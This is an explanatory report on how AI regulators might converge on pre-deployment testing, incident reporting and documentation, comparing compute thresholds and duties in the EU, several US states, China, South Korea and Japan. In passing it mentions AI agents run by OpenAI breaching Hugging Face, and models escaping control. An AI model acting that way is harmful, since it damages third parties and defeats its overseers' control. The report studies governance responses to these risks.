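# If AI Regulators Converge: Shared Pre-Deployment Testing, Incident Reporting and Documentation Across Jurisdictions

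## What would it mean for AI regulators to converge?

Regulatory convergence is the process by which rules or practices in different jurisdictions become more alike. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own power to make rules, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. Regulators of chemicals, medicines and banks have worked on convergence for decades, while regulators of advanced AI have only begun. In this scenario, AI regulators continue to converge and adopt common practices for testing AI models before release, reporting serious incidents, and documenting what a model is and what its developer knows about it.

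### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Applying this definition requires a cutoff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. That cutoff is sensible but hard to write into a statute, so laws often use the amount of computation in training instead. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's threshold is ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

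Compute thresholds like these become outdated quickly. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, a pace at which it grows tenfold in roughly twenty months. Counting only initial training also misses the gains that developers now get from later rounds of training and from letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report from a largely Chinese group of contributors, defines the frontier by capability and sets no compute threshold.

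Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. Testers might ask the model to break into a simulated company network, or try to get it to comply with requests it normally refuses. The results can change what a developer releases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing is called third-party evaluation when a qualified body independent of the developer conducts or reviews it.

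*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that tests are designed to find failures that somebody thought of in advance. Incident reporting is meant to cover the rest. A developer tells a regulator about a serious incident, which is an event involving an AI system that causes, or comes close to causing, harm above a level set by law. Jurisdictions differ in where they set that level and in how they treat near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

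Model documentation includes model cards and safety frameworks. A model card gives a model's purpose, test results and safety features, along with some information about its training data. A safety framework describes which severe risks the developer tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

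Regulators should care about models built in other countries mainly because a model's dangerous abilities go wherever it is used. A model acquires these abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues observe that developers in just two countries, the United States and China, build most of the most capable models, while the risks affect every country. Other governments have to deal with companies that they can neither license nor tax. If a model is good at breaking into computers, a user in one country can use it to attack a hospital in another, where the regulator may have had no say in the model's release.

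The problem is older than AI, and the OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, an overview from an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives smallpox as one example. Several countries had a vaccine in the 19th century, but travellers kept bringing the disease back. Governments agreed on a co-ordinated global programme against it in the late 1950s, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

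### One developer, three markets

Suppose a developer called Alder trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and sells it in three markets, A, B and C. In each market, an official text tells developers of frontier models to test for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and publish documentation. Someone comparing the three texts would conclude that the regulators agree.

Alder's lawyers would not conclude that the three markets have converged, because their rules are similar only in wording. Market A's rules cover Alder's model because they use the EU's compute threshold, but Market B's do not because they use California's. Market C's text covers the model, but it is only guidance, and there is no fine for ignoring it. Alder therefore has one enforceable set of duties, although a casual reader would count three.

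Something close to this happened in 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California and the EU both had incident reporting rules in force. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

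Harmonisation means that the three markets adopt the same rule or technical standard, such as a shared compute threshold, test protocol or incident form. Alder then has only one rulebook to read, but it could still have to run the same test three times if each regulator accepts results only from its own laboratory.

Under mutual recognition, each market keeps its own law, but B accepts A's test report as meeting B's requirement. The OECD divides the costs for traders who face several regulators into finding out what the rules are, adapting the product and proving that it complies. Harmonisation mostly reduces the first two costs, while recognition of test results reduces the third.

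A guide to regulatory co-operation from APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, warns that harmonisation can take a great deal of time and money to set up, and that it limits each member's freedom to choose its own rules. Mutual recognition preserves that freedom, but each member has to trust that the others' laboratories are competent and keep watching in case the others quietly loosen their rules. The guide adds that recognition may work only where the rules are already fairly close, so it is unlikely to resolve deep disagreements.

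In practice governments combine the two. The best-measured case is probably the OECD's system for chemicals, Mutual Acceptance of Data, which the OECD credits with saving more than €309 million a year through reduced testing and more uniform safety tools and policies. The figure shows what accepted evidence can be worth, but it is a poor guide to how soon AI regulators could have such evidence, because chemical testing is an older science than AI testing.

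Regulators could also converge partway, by sharing methods of measurement but keeping their own pass marks. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI, argues that common standards can link different legal regimes without harmonising their thresholds. A, B and C would all measure in the same way how much Alder's model helps a novice with a dangerous pathogen, but A might still forbid a score that B tolerates. Such a standard needs no treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a simpler route, in which government AI safety institutes agree on the best steps for a given test and those steps become a standard as each country writes them into its own rules.

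### Three versions of the scenario

"Regulators converge" could describe almost anything from a press release to a binding treaty. Three versions cover most of that range.

| Version | Who takes part | What regulators enforce | Whose evidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wording | Any number of jurisdictions | Little or nothing | Each regulator's own, if it asks for any |
| Recognition group | A limited group | Similar duties, under each member's own law | Any member's, throughout the group |
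| Binding common minimum | Nearly all important jurisdictions, including the United States and China | The same minimum duties | Evidence gathered by an agreed method, for the minimum only, with a right to recheck |

The weakest form of convergence is common wording, and much of the world is close to it. Schwab and colleagues write that the twenty jurisdictions they mapped "converge on form, but diverge on force". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026, is similar. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents. But the declaration leaves oversight to national authorities and sets no penalties. On a formal mechanism for sharing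 incident reports, it goes no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Neither the United States nor China signed. The White House has its own document with leading AI companies, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026) describes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as voluntary and pointing towards self-regulation.

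In a recognition group, regulators handle enforcement. If A and B form one, Alder tests its model once, under A's supervision, and B accepts the report. Alder deals separately with market C, which stays outside the group. The group has leverage over any developer that wants to sell to its members, including developers based elsewhere. That leverage depends on how much those sales matter to the developer, and a group without the United States or China would be trying to govern models built mostly by non-members.

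The binding common minimum closes that gap. Any jurisdiction can still ask for more. The duties might be few. For example, a rule could require every frontier developer to test before release whether a model can help with biological weapons, and to report any model that escapes its control. That rule would qualify if Washington, Beijing and nearly all the other important regulators enforced it. The definition includes the right to recheck because rivals are unlikely to trust each other's laboratories.

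The versions in the table are not necessarily stages, each leading to the next. A recognition group could remain stable and never grow, and the United States and China could agree on a thin minimum before any recognition group existed.

### Fragmentation, a world regulator and a halt

Under fragmented rules, jurisdictions have different requirements and don't accept each other's evidence. Alder runs three sets of tests, files three kinds of report, and may face a disclosure that one market requires and another forbids. Common wording can make the rules look aligned while leaving most of this fragmentation in place.

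A single world regulator would have its own authority over models. Milder proposals borrow from nuclear policy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines national regulation with AI counterparts of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2026 more than 20 leaders called for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In all three versions of convergence, however, national regulators keep the decision about Alder's model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that compute thresholds, testing and incident reporting can work together without adding up to "a world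 government in waiting". The distinction is not sharp, since a binding minimum might need some international body to check compliance.

A treaty to halt development would restrict the building of the models themselves. The first article of the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bars parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and from permitting work that materially advances towards it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on strategic weapons as a possible model for how long such a treaty might last and how parties might leave it. The 1991 treaty had a term of 15 years and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. More than 60 organisations and experts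 have also signed the appeal for a halt in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

Convergence, unlike a halt, leaves Alder free to build and release its model if it meets the conditions. But if regulators set a common minimum so strict that no new model could pass, they would in effect impose a halt.

### A scenario is not a forecast

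A scenario is a consistent account of a possible future that people use to test choices, whereas a forecast states how likely something is. Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, without saying which is most probable. A regulator can still use these three paths by asking whether a planned rule would work under each. Published scenario exercises on AI governance take much the same approach.

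A convincing scenario is easy to mistake for a probable one, because adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The binding common minimum, for example, has four conditions: the United States enforces duties, China does, the other important jurisdictions do, and all of them agree on a threshold. If each condition had an independent 70 per cent chance (an invented figure), the chance of all four would be $0.7^4$, or about 24 per cent. Real conditions are not independent, and a frightening incident might bring about several at once, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

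### Two claims to test

Supporters of convergence claim that it strengthens control of global risks, while opponents claim that its burdens slow innovation. Both could be right, or each could be right about one version of convergence and wrong about another. Common wording, for example, places almost no burden on Alder but may also do very little to control those risks.

People disagree about convergence partly because they compare it with different alternatives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats harmonisation across jurisdictions as critical to reducing the compliance burden on developers. That is plausible if the alternative is three separate sets of tests, but if the alternative is no duties at all, any enforced duty adds to the burden, however well regulators have aligned it. Policymakers who act early can also entrench measures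 that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A common rule raises the stakes of both acting early and waiting, because more countries share the result.

The same agreement can therefore lighten or add to a developer's burden, depending on where the developer already sells. For Alder, a test that the law already requires in market A costs nothing extra there but is a new expense in market C.

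## How similar are the rules today?

Three research groups compared AI rules internationally in 2026, but they chose different countries and counted different things. The first found that rules for frontier AI share a few core duties but differ in whom and what they cover. The second found that few of the rules are legally binding. The third found that countries are further along with institutions and standards than with incident reporting or controls on deployment. Each study has weaknesses that limit how far its numbers can be trusted, and one appears to have a date and a count wrong.

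### Nine frameworks, four shared duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, with a cutoff of June 2026. Six are bills from US states. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can meet the AI Act; the commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024; and a proposal that the developer Anthropic wrote for lawmakers.

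All nine require developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Most also ask developers to guard their models against theft, protect whistleblowers and report incidents.

Nine out of nine is weaker evidence of similar rules than it sounds. Only three of the state bills, those of California, New York and Illinois, had passed. California's governor vetoed a fourth, SB 1047, in 2024, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending. The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal are not laws. CSIS also chose only texts about frontier developers, and none of them comes from China, South Korea or Japan.

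The people behind the texts overlapped too. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code, and CSIS notes that largely the same few companies commented on all the frameworks. The nine texts are closer to successive drafts of one idea than to views that nine governments reached separately.

The frameworks differ mostly in scope. The California and New York laws bind only the developer, while Illinois also puts duties on outside evaluators. SB 1047 would also have covered companies that rent out computing power. Every US bill covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself, and the EU code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

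California and the EU define disaster very differently. California's statute sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the EU, a single death can be a serious incident, and so can serious harm to property or the environment. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because California also requires reports of some smaller events, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. Even so, the EU law covers far more kinds of harm.

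The US bills have grown more alike partly by dropping their stricter requirements. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York does. An early version of New York's act barred developers from deploying a model that was too risky, but legislators removed that ban before the act became law. Illinois is a partial exception, since its act kept a requirement for third-party evaluation. On the whole, though, the states converged on the least demanding version, which mainly required developers to disclose what they were already doing.

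### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions where nobody trains frontier models, from Peru and Kenya to Japan and the EU. Between June and July 2026, five researchers reviewed primary texts (statutes, guidance, strategies and bills) and split each one into provisions, roughly one per section. They kept the provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models; prohibiting uses and monitoring for breaches; and reporting serious incidents. A blank in their data means that they completed a search and found nothing.

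The final set contains 101 documents and 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions on evaluating AI. Of the 136 provisions in total, 90 provide for self-assessment. Only six are binding, and four of those require someone to carry out an evaluation. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

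In the paper's abstract, Schwab and colleagues make a stronger claim, that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. That seems slightly too strong, because in the body they count two binding evaluation provisions that apply to the company that built the model, one of which is Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI. It is safer to say that the EU has such a duty and at most one of the other nineteen jurisdictions does. The finding on serious incidents is clearer, since they found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to report them.

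The 22 per cent figure needs some care because it counts all sections of text equally, regardless of their importance. Article 55 of the AI Act, which binds every developer selling the largest models in the EU, counts as one provision, while a resolution on how Brazilian courts use AI counts as several. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which they acknowledge helps make the EU's rules look complete.

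Legal form can also mislead in the other direction. Japan has no binding provisions in the data, but a Japanese expert told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The UK has twelve binding provisions, but all are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

### Twenty-four countries, including the United States and China

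Neither of these studies covers China, and Schwab and colleagues also leave out the United States. The report by Qiao and colleagues covers both countries. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published it in November 2026. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions, but one of the three co-leads is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors include people from the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit.

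This setting matters because the report assesses China alongside its rivals, and because some contributors work for companies that China's rules govern, such as Baidu and Alibaba Cloud. The report gives no country an overall score or rank, which removes the most obvious temptation to flatter the host but also leaves out a comparison that many readers would want.

The team answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public evidence up to 31 August 2026, then used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. A country in the top two tiers has what the report calls "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reach that level for setting standards, and more than half do for laws and policies. Only about a quarter reach it for incident reporting, and about a fifth for controls on deployment.

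Part of that drop, which looks like the same gap between writing rules and enforcing them, comes from the marking scheme, which is stricter on deployment controls than on laws. A country can reach the second tier on laws with one AI-specific rule and one investigation of an AI product, but it reaches the second tier on deployment controls only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024.

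These shares are approximate for two other reasons. France, Germany and Italy each get credit for the same EU law. Many of the questions are about AI in general, so a privacy regulator's decision against a chatbot can raise a country's tier even if no frontier developer there has to test anything. The result for incident reporting is easier to believe because Schwab and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Ten of their twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

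### Nine regimes side by side

The table below lists who has to do what under nine regimes as of early December 2026, since none of the three studies gives a simple list. It includes only the duties that affect developers of general-purpose models.

| Regime | Legal status | Who is in scope | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Full duties above $10^{25}$ operations, or if the AI Office designates the model | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it |
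| California (SB 53) | Binding since January 2026 | Models above $10^{26}$ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds 500 million dollars | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Same compute and revenue figures as California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Approved in 2026 | Frontier developers and their outside evaluators | Similar to California, plus third-party evaluation |
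| US federal policy | Voluntary agreements, with bills in draft | Companies that choose to take part | Give the government access before release |
| UK | No binding duty on model developers | Companies that choose to submit models | None, though a state institute tests by agreement |
| China | Binding rules for AI services | Services for the public, whatever the model's size | Follow rules on content, labelling and human-like chatbots |
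| South Korea (framework act) | Binding since January 2026 | Models above $10^{26}$ operations that also meet two other tests | Assess and manage risks |
| Japan | A promotion law and official guidance | Businesses generally, and suppliers to government | Follow guidelines, and pass checks to sell to ministries |

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, which causes confusion about its dates. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delays in the news mostly concern the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed those rules but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

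Even in the EU, much of the detail is less binding than the main duty. The Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it. According to Schwab and colleagues, the EU also has no harmonised technical standard for general-purpose models yet, so developers cannot gain a legal presumption of compliance by meeting one.

US federal policy is the hardest to summarize. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws. The White House then considered requiring a government review before such releases, but its June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

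CSIS reports that on 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive blocking non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive applied only to those models and did not create a standing requirement for developers to test future ones.

Congress could change this row and several others. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. One bipartisan House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its section on frontier models centers on the same core duties as the state laws it would displace.

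*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators' draft goes further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws. If Congress passed either draft, federal rules could replace much of what is in the California, New York and Illinois rows. That would reduce the differences inside the United States. It might also bring the country closer to the EU, depending on which draft passed.

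China's rules are binding, but they largely govern what a service does in public. Qiao and colleagues list measures on generative AI services, labels for synthetic content and chatbots that act like people. The duties these measures place on developers overlap only slightly with the EU's duty to find out whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

South Korea's rules are the closest in design to the EU's, with a binding statute, a compute threshold and duties that apply to developers. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so the law has had little practical effect so far.

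### Who has to comply?

Suppose that Alder, the developer from the earlier example, trains its next model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations and has 300 million dollars in annual revenue. If $C$ is training compute and $R$ is annual revenue, three of the tests look like this:

- **EU, full duties:** $C > 10^{25}$, or the AI Office designates the model.
- **South Korea:** $C \geq 10^{26}$, and the model is state of the art, and its potential impact is severe.
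- **California, full duties:** $C > 10^{26}$, and $R$ is more than 500 million dollars.

The EU is the only one of the nine that would treat Alder's model as a frontier model. The model is five times over the threshold, and Alder's revenue makes no difference. Unless Alder rebuts the presumption that the model carries systemic risk, it would have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it.

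The model uses half the compute needed to fall under California's law, so the law does not apply, regardless of revenue. The same is true in New York. Illinois very likely excludes Alder too, since CSIS finds that the state bills largely follow the $10^{26}$ figure from an executive order by President Biden. South Korea excludes it because a model must meet all three tests to be covered, and this one fails the first.

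The US federal government and the UK would be willing to test the model if Alder offered it. Japan would expect Alder to follow its guidelines. China's rules would apply if Alder offered the model to the public there, but mainly to the service's output. So only one of the nine regimes legally requires Alder to test for dangerous abilities, although nearly all have published something on the subject.

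The answer changes quickly with compute. Training compute at the frontier doubles about every six months, and if Alder kept that pace, it would reach $10^{26}$ after one doubling. Above that threshold, California would require it to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report critical incidents. Its revenue would still be too low for it to have to publish a safety framework. CSIS describes the revenue test as a condition for the whole law, but the statute applies it only to the additional duties for large developers.

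The difference in thresholds probably matters little for the biggest companies, because their newest models presumably exceed both. It matters more for companies just behind them and for efficient models that achieve a lot with little compute. The EU's AI Office can designate such models directly. California's bill once included a weaker provision that only let the attorney general send the legislature a proposal, but lawmakers removed it.

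The number of models over the threshold is less clear. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above $10^{26}$ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$, and concluded that California's law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. The count relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and developers seldom publish the figures needed to make such estimates. All three models also date from 2025, which is several generations ago in this industry.

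California's statute also counts compute more broadly, adding the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. Anthropic, which is missing from the CSIS list, published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025. The count of three is best read as a minimum, and the true number is probably much higher.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, not in January 2027 as CSIS states. That is why California officials were already deciding in 2026 whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. CSIS may have confused the two laws, since January 2027 is the start date for New York's act.

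### Mostly common wording

Of the scenario's three versions, today's rules look most like common wording. Most jurisdictions have a text on testing or risk assessment, but in most of them a developer could ignore it without breaking the law. A binding common minimum is a long way off, because the US federal government relies on agreements with companies and China's binding rules mostly cover other subjects.

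The EU, California and South Korea now impose overlapping duities as well as using common wording, and New York will join them in January. The duties overlap enough that one could imagine these jurisdictions as the start of a recognition group, but they don't appear to accept one another's evidence, as members of such a group would have to. The closest provision is a clause in California's statute that lets state officials treat an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting as sufficient. The clause covers only federal rules, so Alder couldn't use it for a report it had already filed in Brussels.

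One of Qiao and colleagues' indicators has "mutual recognition of certification" in its name, and fewer than 30 per cent of their countries reach its top two tiers. That figure overstates recognition, because a country can reach the second tier through cross-border investigations and rulings against foreign providers, without recognising any foreign certificates. When Alder grows large enough for California or South Korea to regulate it, it may be able to reuse some of its European paperwork, but it should expect each regulator to assess it from scratch.

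## What could bring regulators to common rules?

Regulators can arrive at common rules without negotiating them. Companies spread the EU's privacy rules around the world largely on their own, and legislatures often borrow one another's laws. Common rules could also come from company lobbying, technical standards, a shared crisis or formal diplomacy. None of these six routes has yet led a group of AI regulators to accept one another's evidence, and some probably never could without help from the others.

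### One product for every market

The law professor Anu Bradford calls the first route the Brussels effect. It starts when the EU sets a strict rule for everyone who sells there. A global company finds the EU market too valuable to leave, and running one product is cheaper than running two, so it follows the EU rule everywhere. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the company then lobbies other governments to adopt the same rule, because its spending on compliance becomes a barrier to its competitors.

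In 2024 the Council of the EU, quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, announced that the AI Act "can set a global standard". The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the OECD lists fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request a recall, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

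The EU rule then spreads if one product for all markets is cheaper than two. This happens when $D > S$, where $D$ is the yearly cost of running a separate version for laxer markets and $S$ is what the company saves each year by following the laxer rules there. For privacy, $D$ was large. Companies had rebuilt their data pipelines, consent systems and storage to satisfy the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a second, weaker set would have cost more than it saved. The effect has lasted. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still use GDPR terms in their privacy policies.

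AI compliance may be easier to split by jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues summarise an April 2026 argument by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, that the trained model can stay identical everywhere while the documents around it change. Alder, for example, could give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else a two-page notice. Alder has already built the model, which is the expensive part, so $D$ is small.

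Schwab and colleagues contrast this with an October 2025 article by M. V. Iradukunda, who points out that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so the code would become the global baseline for companies that sign it.

The two disagree less than it first appears, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Reducing the risks of these models may eventually require changing the models themselves, and Christoph thinks EU rules could shape practice in this area if the EU specifies them early enough. The remaining factual question is how much of what the EU requires changes the model itself.

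The answer probably differs between practices. Once Alder has run a test for dangerous abilities for Brussels, it knows the result for every market where it sells the same model. Only some safeguards can differ by market. If Alder trains the model to refuse a request, the model will refuse it everywhere, but Alder could switch on a separate filter in Paris and leave it off in Dallas. Incident reports are the easiest to handle separately in each market, as the different treatment of the Hugging Face breach in the EU and California showed.

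Alder could also launch late in Europe. When developers replace their models every few months, a delay might cost less than changing the model for everyone. The rest of the world would then get the model before any European check.

There is little evidence of a Brussels effect for AI. While the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast that parts of it would spread abroad, both through companies following the rules outside the EU and through other governments copying them. They thought the effect on companies was especially likely at large US firms with systems the Act classes as high-risk. The EU has since postponed the rules for those systems, so the forecast has not had a fair test.

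The privacy study also found little sign of the AI Act. Mistral, a French company, was the only provider to cite it explicitly, in a supplementary document. But the study dates from November 2025, three months after the duties for general-purpose models began and nine months before the Commission could fine anyone. Privacy policies are also unlikely to mention a duty to test whether models can help with biological weapons.

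At its strongest, the Brussels effect changes what developers do without changing what any other regulator requires. A regulator in Canberra might get a better-tested model without doing anything, but would have no right to see the results or to stop a release. The Brussels effect alone therefore does not reach even the recognition group. It mostly makes the next step easier, since Alder has little extra to do when Australia writes into law a duty the company already meets in Europe.

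### Borrowed laws

Legislatures can take that step by copying one another's laws, as New York and Illinois did with much of California's. A legislator who borrows a bill already knows its costs and who opposes it. A company that already files a report in California has little reason to oppose a similar requirement in New York. New York and California have also co-ordinated their definitions of AI incidents, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a July 2026 discussion.

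The EU has had fewer imitators. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and the United States, names Peru as the standout, with two AI laws modeled on the EU's. Analysts doubt that Peru has the oversight to enforce them. The paper found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks.

According to Schwab and colleagues, bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would all require providers to evaluate models, assess systemic risk and report serious incidents. No other non-EU text in their sample would impose all three duties. None of the four bills has passed.

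Cost may explain some of the gap between drafting rules and passing them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that developing countries choose a regulatory model more for the cost of adopting it than for the quality of its rights. A country can adopt a definition just by drafting it, but a duty to evaluate frontier models also requires evaluators. The drafters of India's data protection law, for example, borrowed European terms such as "purpose" and "consent" even where they did not borrow the structure.

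Voluntary texts can become law too. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act said some of its sections were directly inspired by the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers. They may have been partly polite to the G7, but the timing is consistent with their account. The G7 published the code in October 2023, two months before EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act.

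Copying laws can give several jurisdictions the similar duties that a recognition group needs, as it already has for a few US states. But it does not produce recognition unless somebody also drafts a clause accepting another regulator's evidence. Legislators tend to leave out this clause because a copied law usually comes with a local regulator and form. They may also copy the weakest available text, as the US states did when they dropped the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed bill.

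### Companies that want one rulebook

At a lunch in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked the G7 leaders for common standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the proposal self-serving but worth accepting with changes.

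The companies did not get the standards body they wanted. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, and that the one calling for a harmonised framework was about protecting children online. The leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, but their final texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima process, whose reporting framework officials had updated a month earlier.

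Companies can want a single rulebook without wanting a strict one. A company that sells in twenty countries saves money if all twenty adopt the same demanding rule, but it saves more if they all adopt the same weak one. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House, lists industry pressure among the reasons the EU has shifted from safety towards competitiveness. Brookings makes a related complaint that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem while letting governments merely appear to be acting.

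As a remedy, Brookings points to two international bodies whose standards have consequences. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes rules against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them. The Basel Committee writes capital rules for banks, which national regulators then enforce. Central bankers founded the committee in 1974, not after the 2008 financial crisis, as Brookings says. The error matters for AI because it hides that the committee was already decades old when governments needed it for their biggest reform.

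Company pressure best fits the recognition group, which would let companies test once and sell everywhere. That is close to what the executives asked for. Hassabis's proposal for a body of democracies would leave out China, so it could not achieve the binding common minimum even if every G7 government accepted it. Companies also want the savings from recognition more than they want the enforcement, so governments would have to insist on both.

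### Shared methods

Regulators cannot accept a foreign test report that they cannot interpret. Much of the work on this problem happens in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government institutes that study and test AI. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, but not China.

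On this route, institutes first agree on how to run a test and describe the results, then a standards organisation writes the method down, and finally regulators refer to that standard in their own rules. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner, C. Hodes, who calls this "convergence through practice" and expects voluntary commitments to gradually become market expectations that work like regulation.

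Christoph thinks regulators can start by agreeing on the format of the report, without having to use the same test. The report would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they drew out its abilities, what statistics they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the evaluation met Japan's threshold without ordering a second test.

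Several parts of a common system already exist. The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. MLCommons, an industry group, has a safety benchmark covering twelve kinds of hazard. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports is meant to align with the OECD's reporting framework. But Christoph warns that there are few qualified evaluators, and that the European standards bodies are working mainly on high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. Those bodies approved the first AI standard from their responsible committee only this summer.

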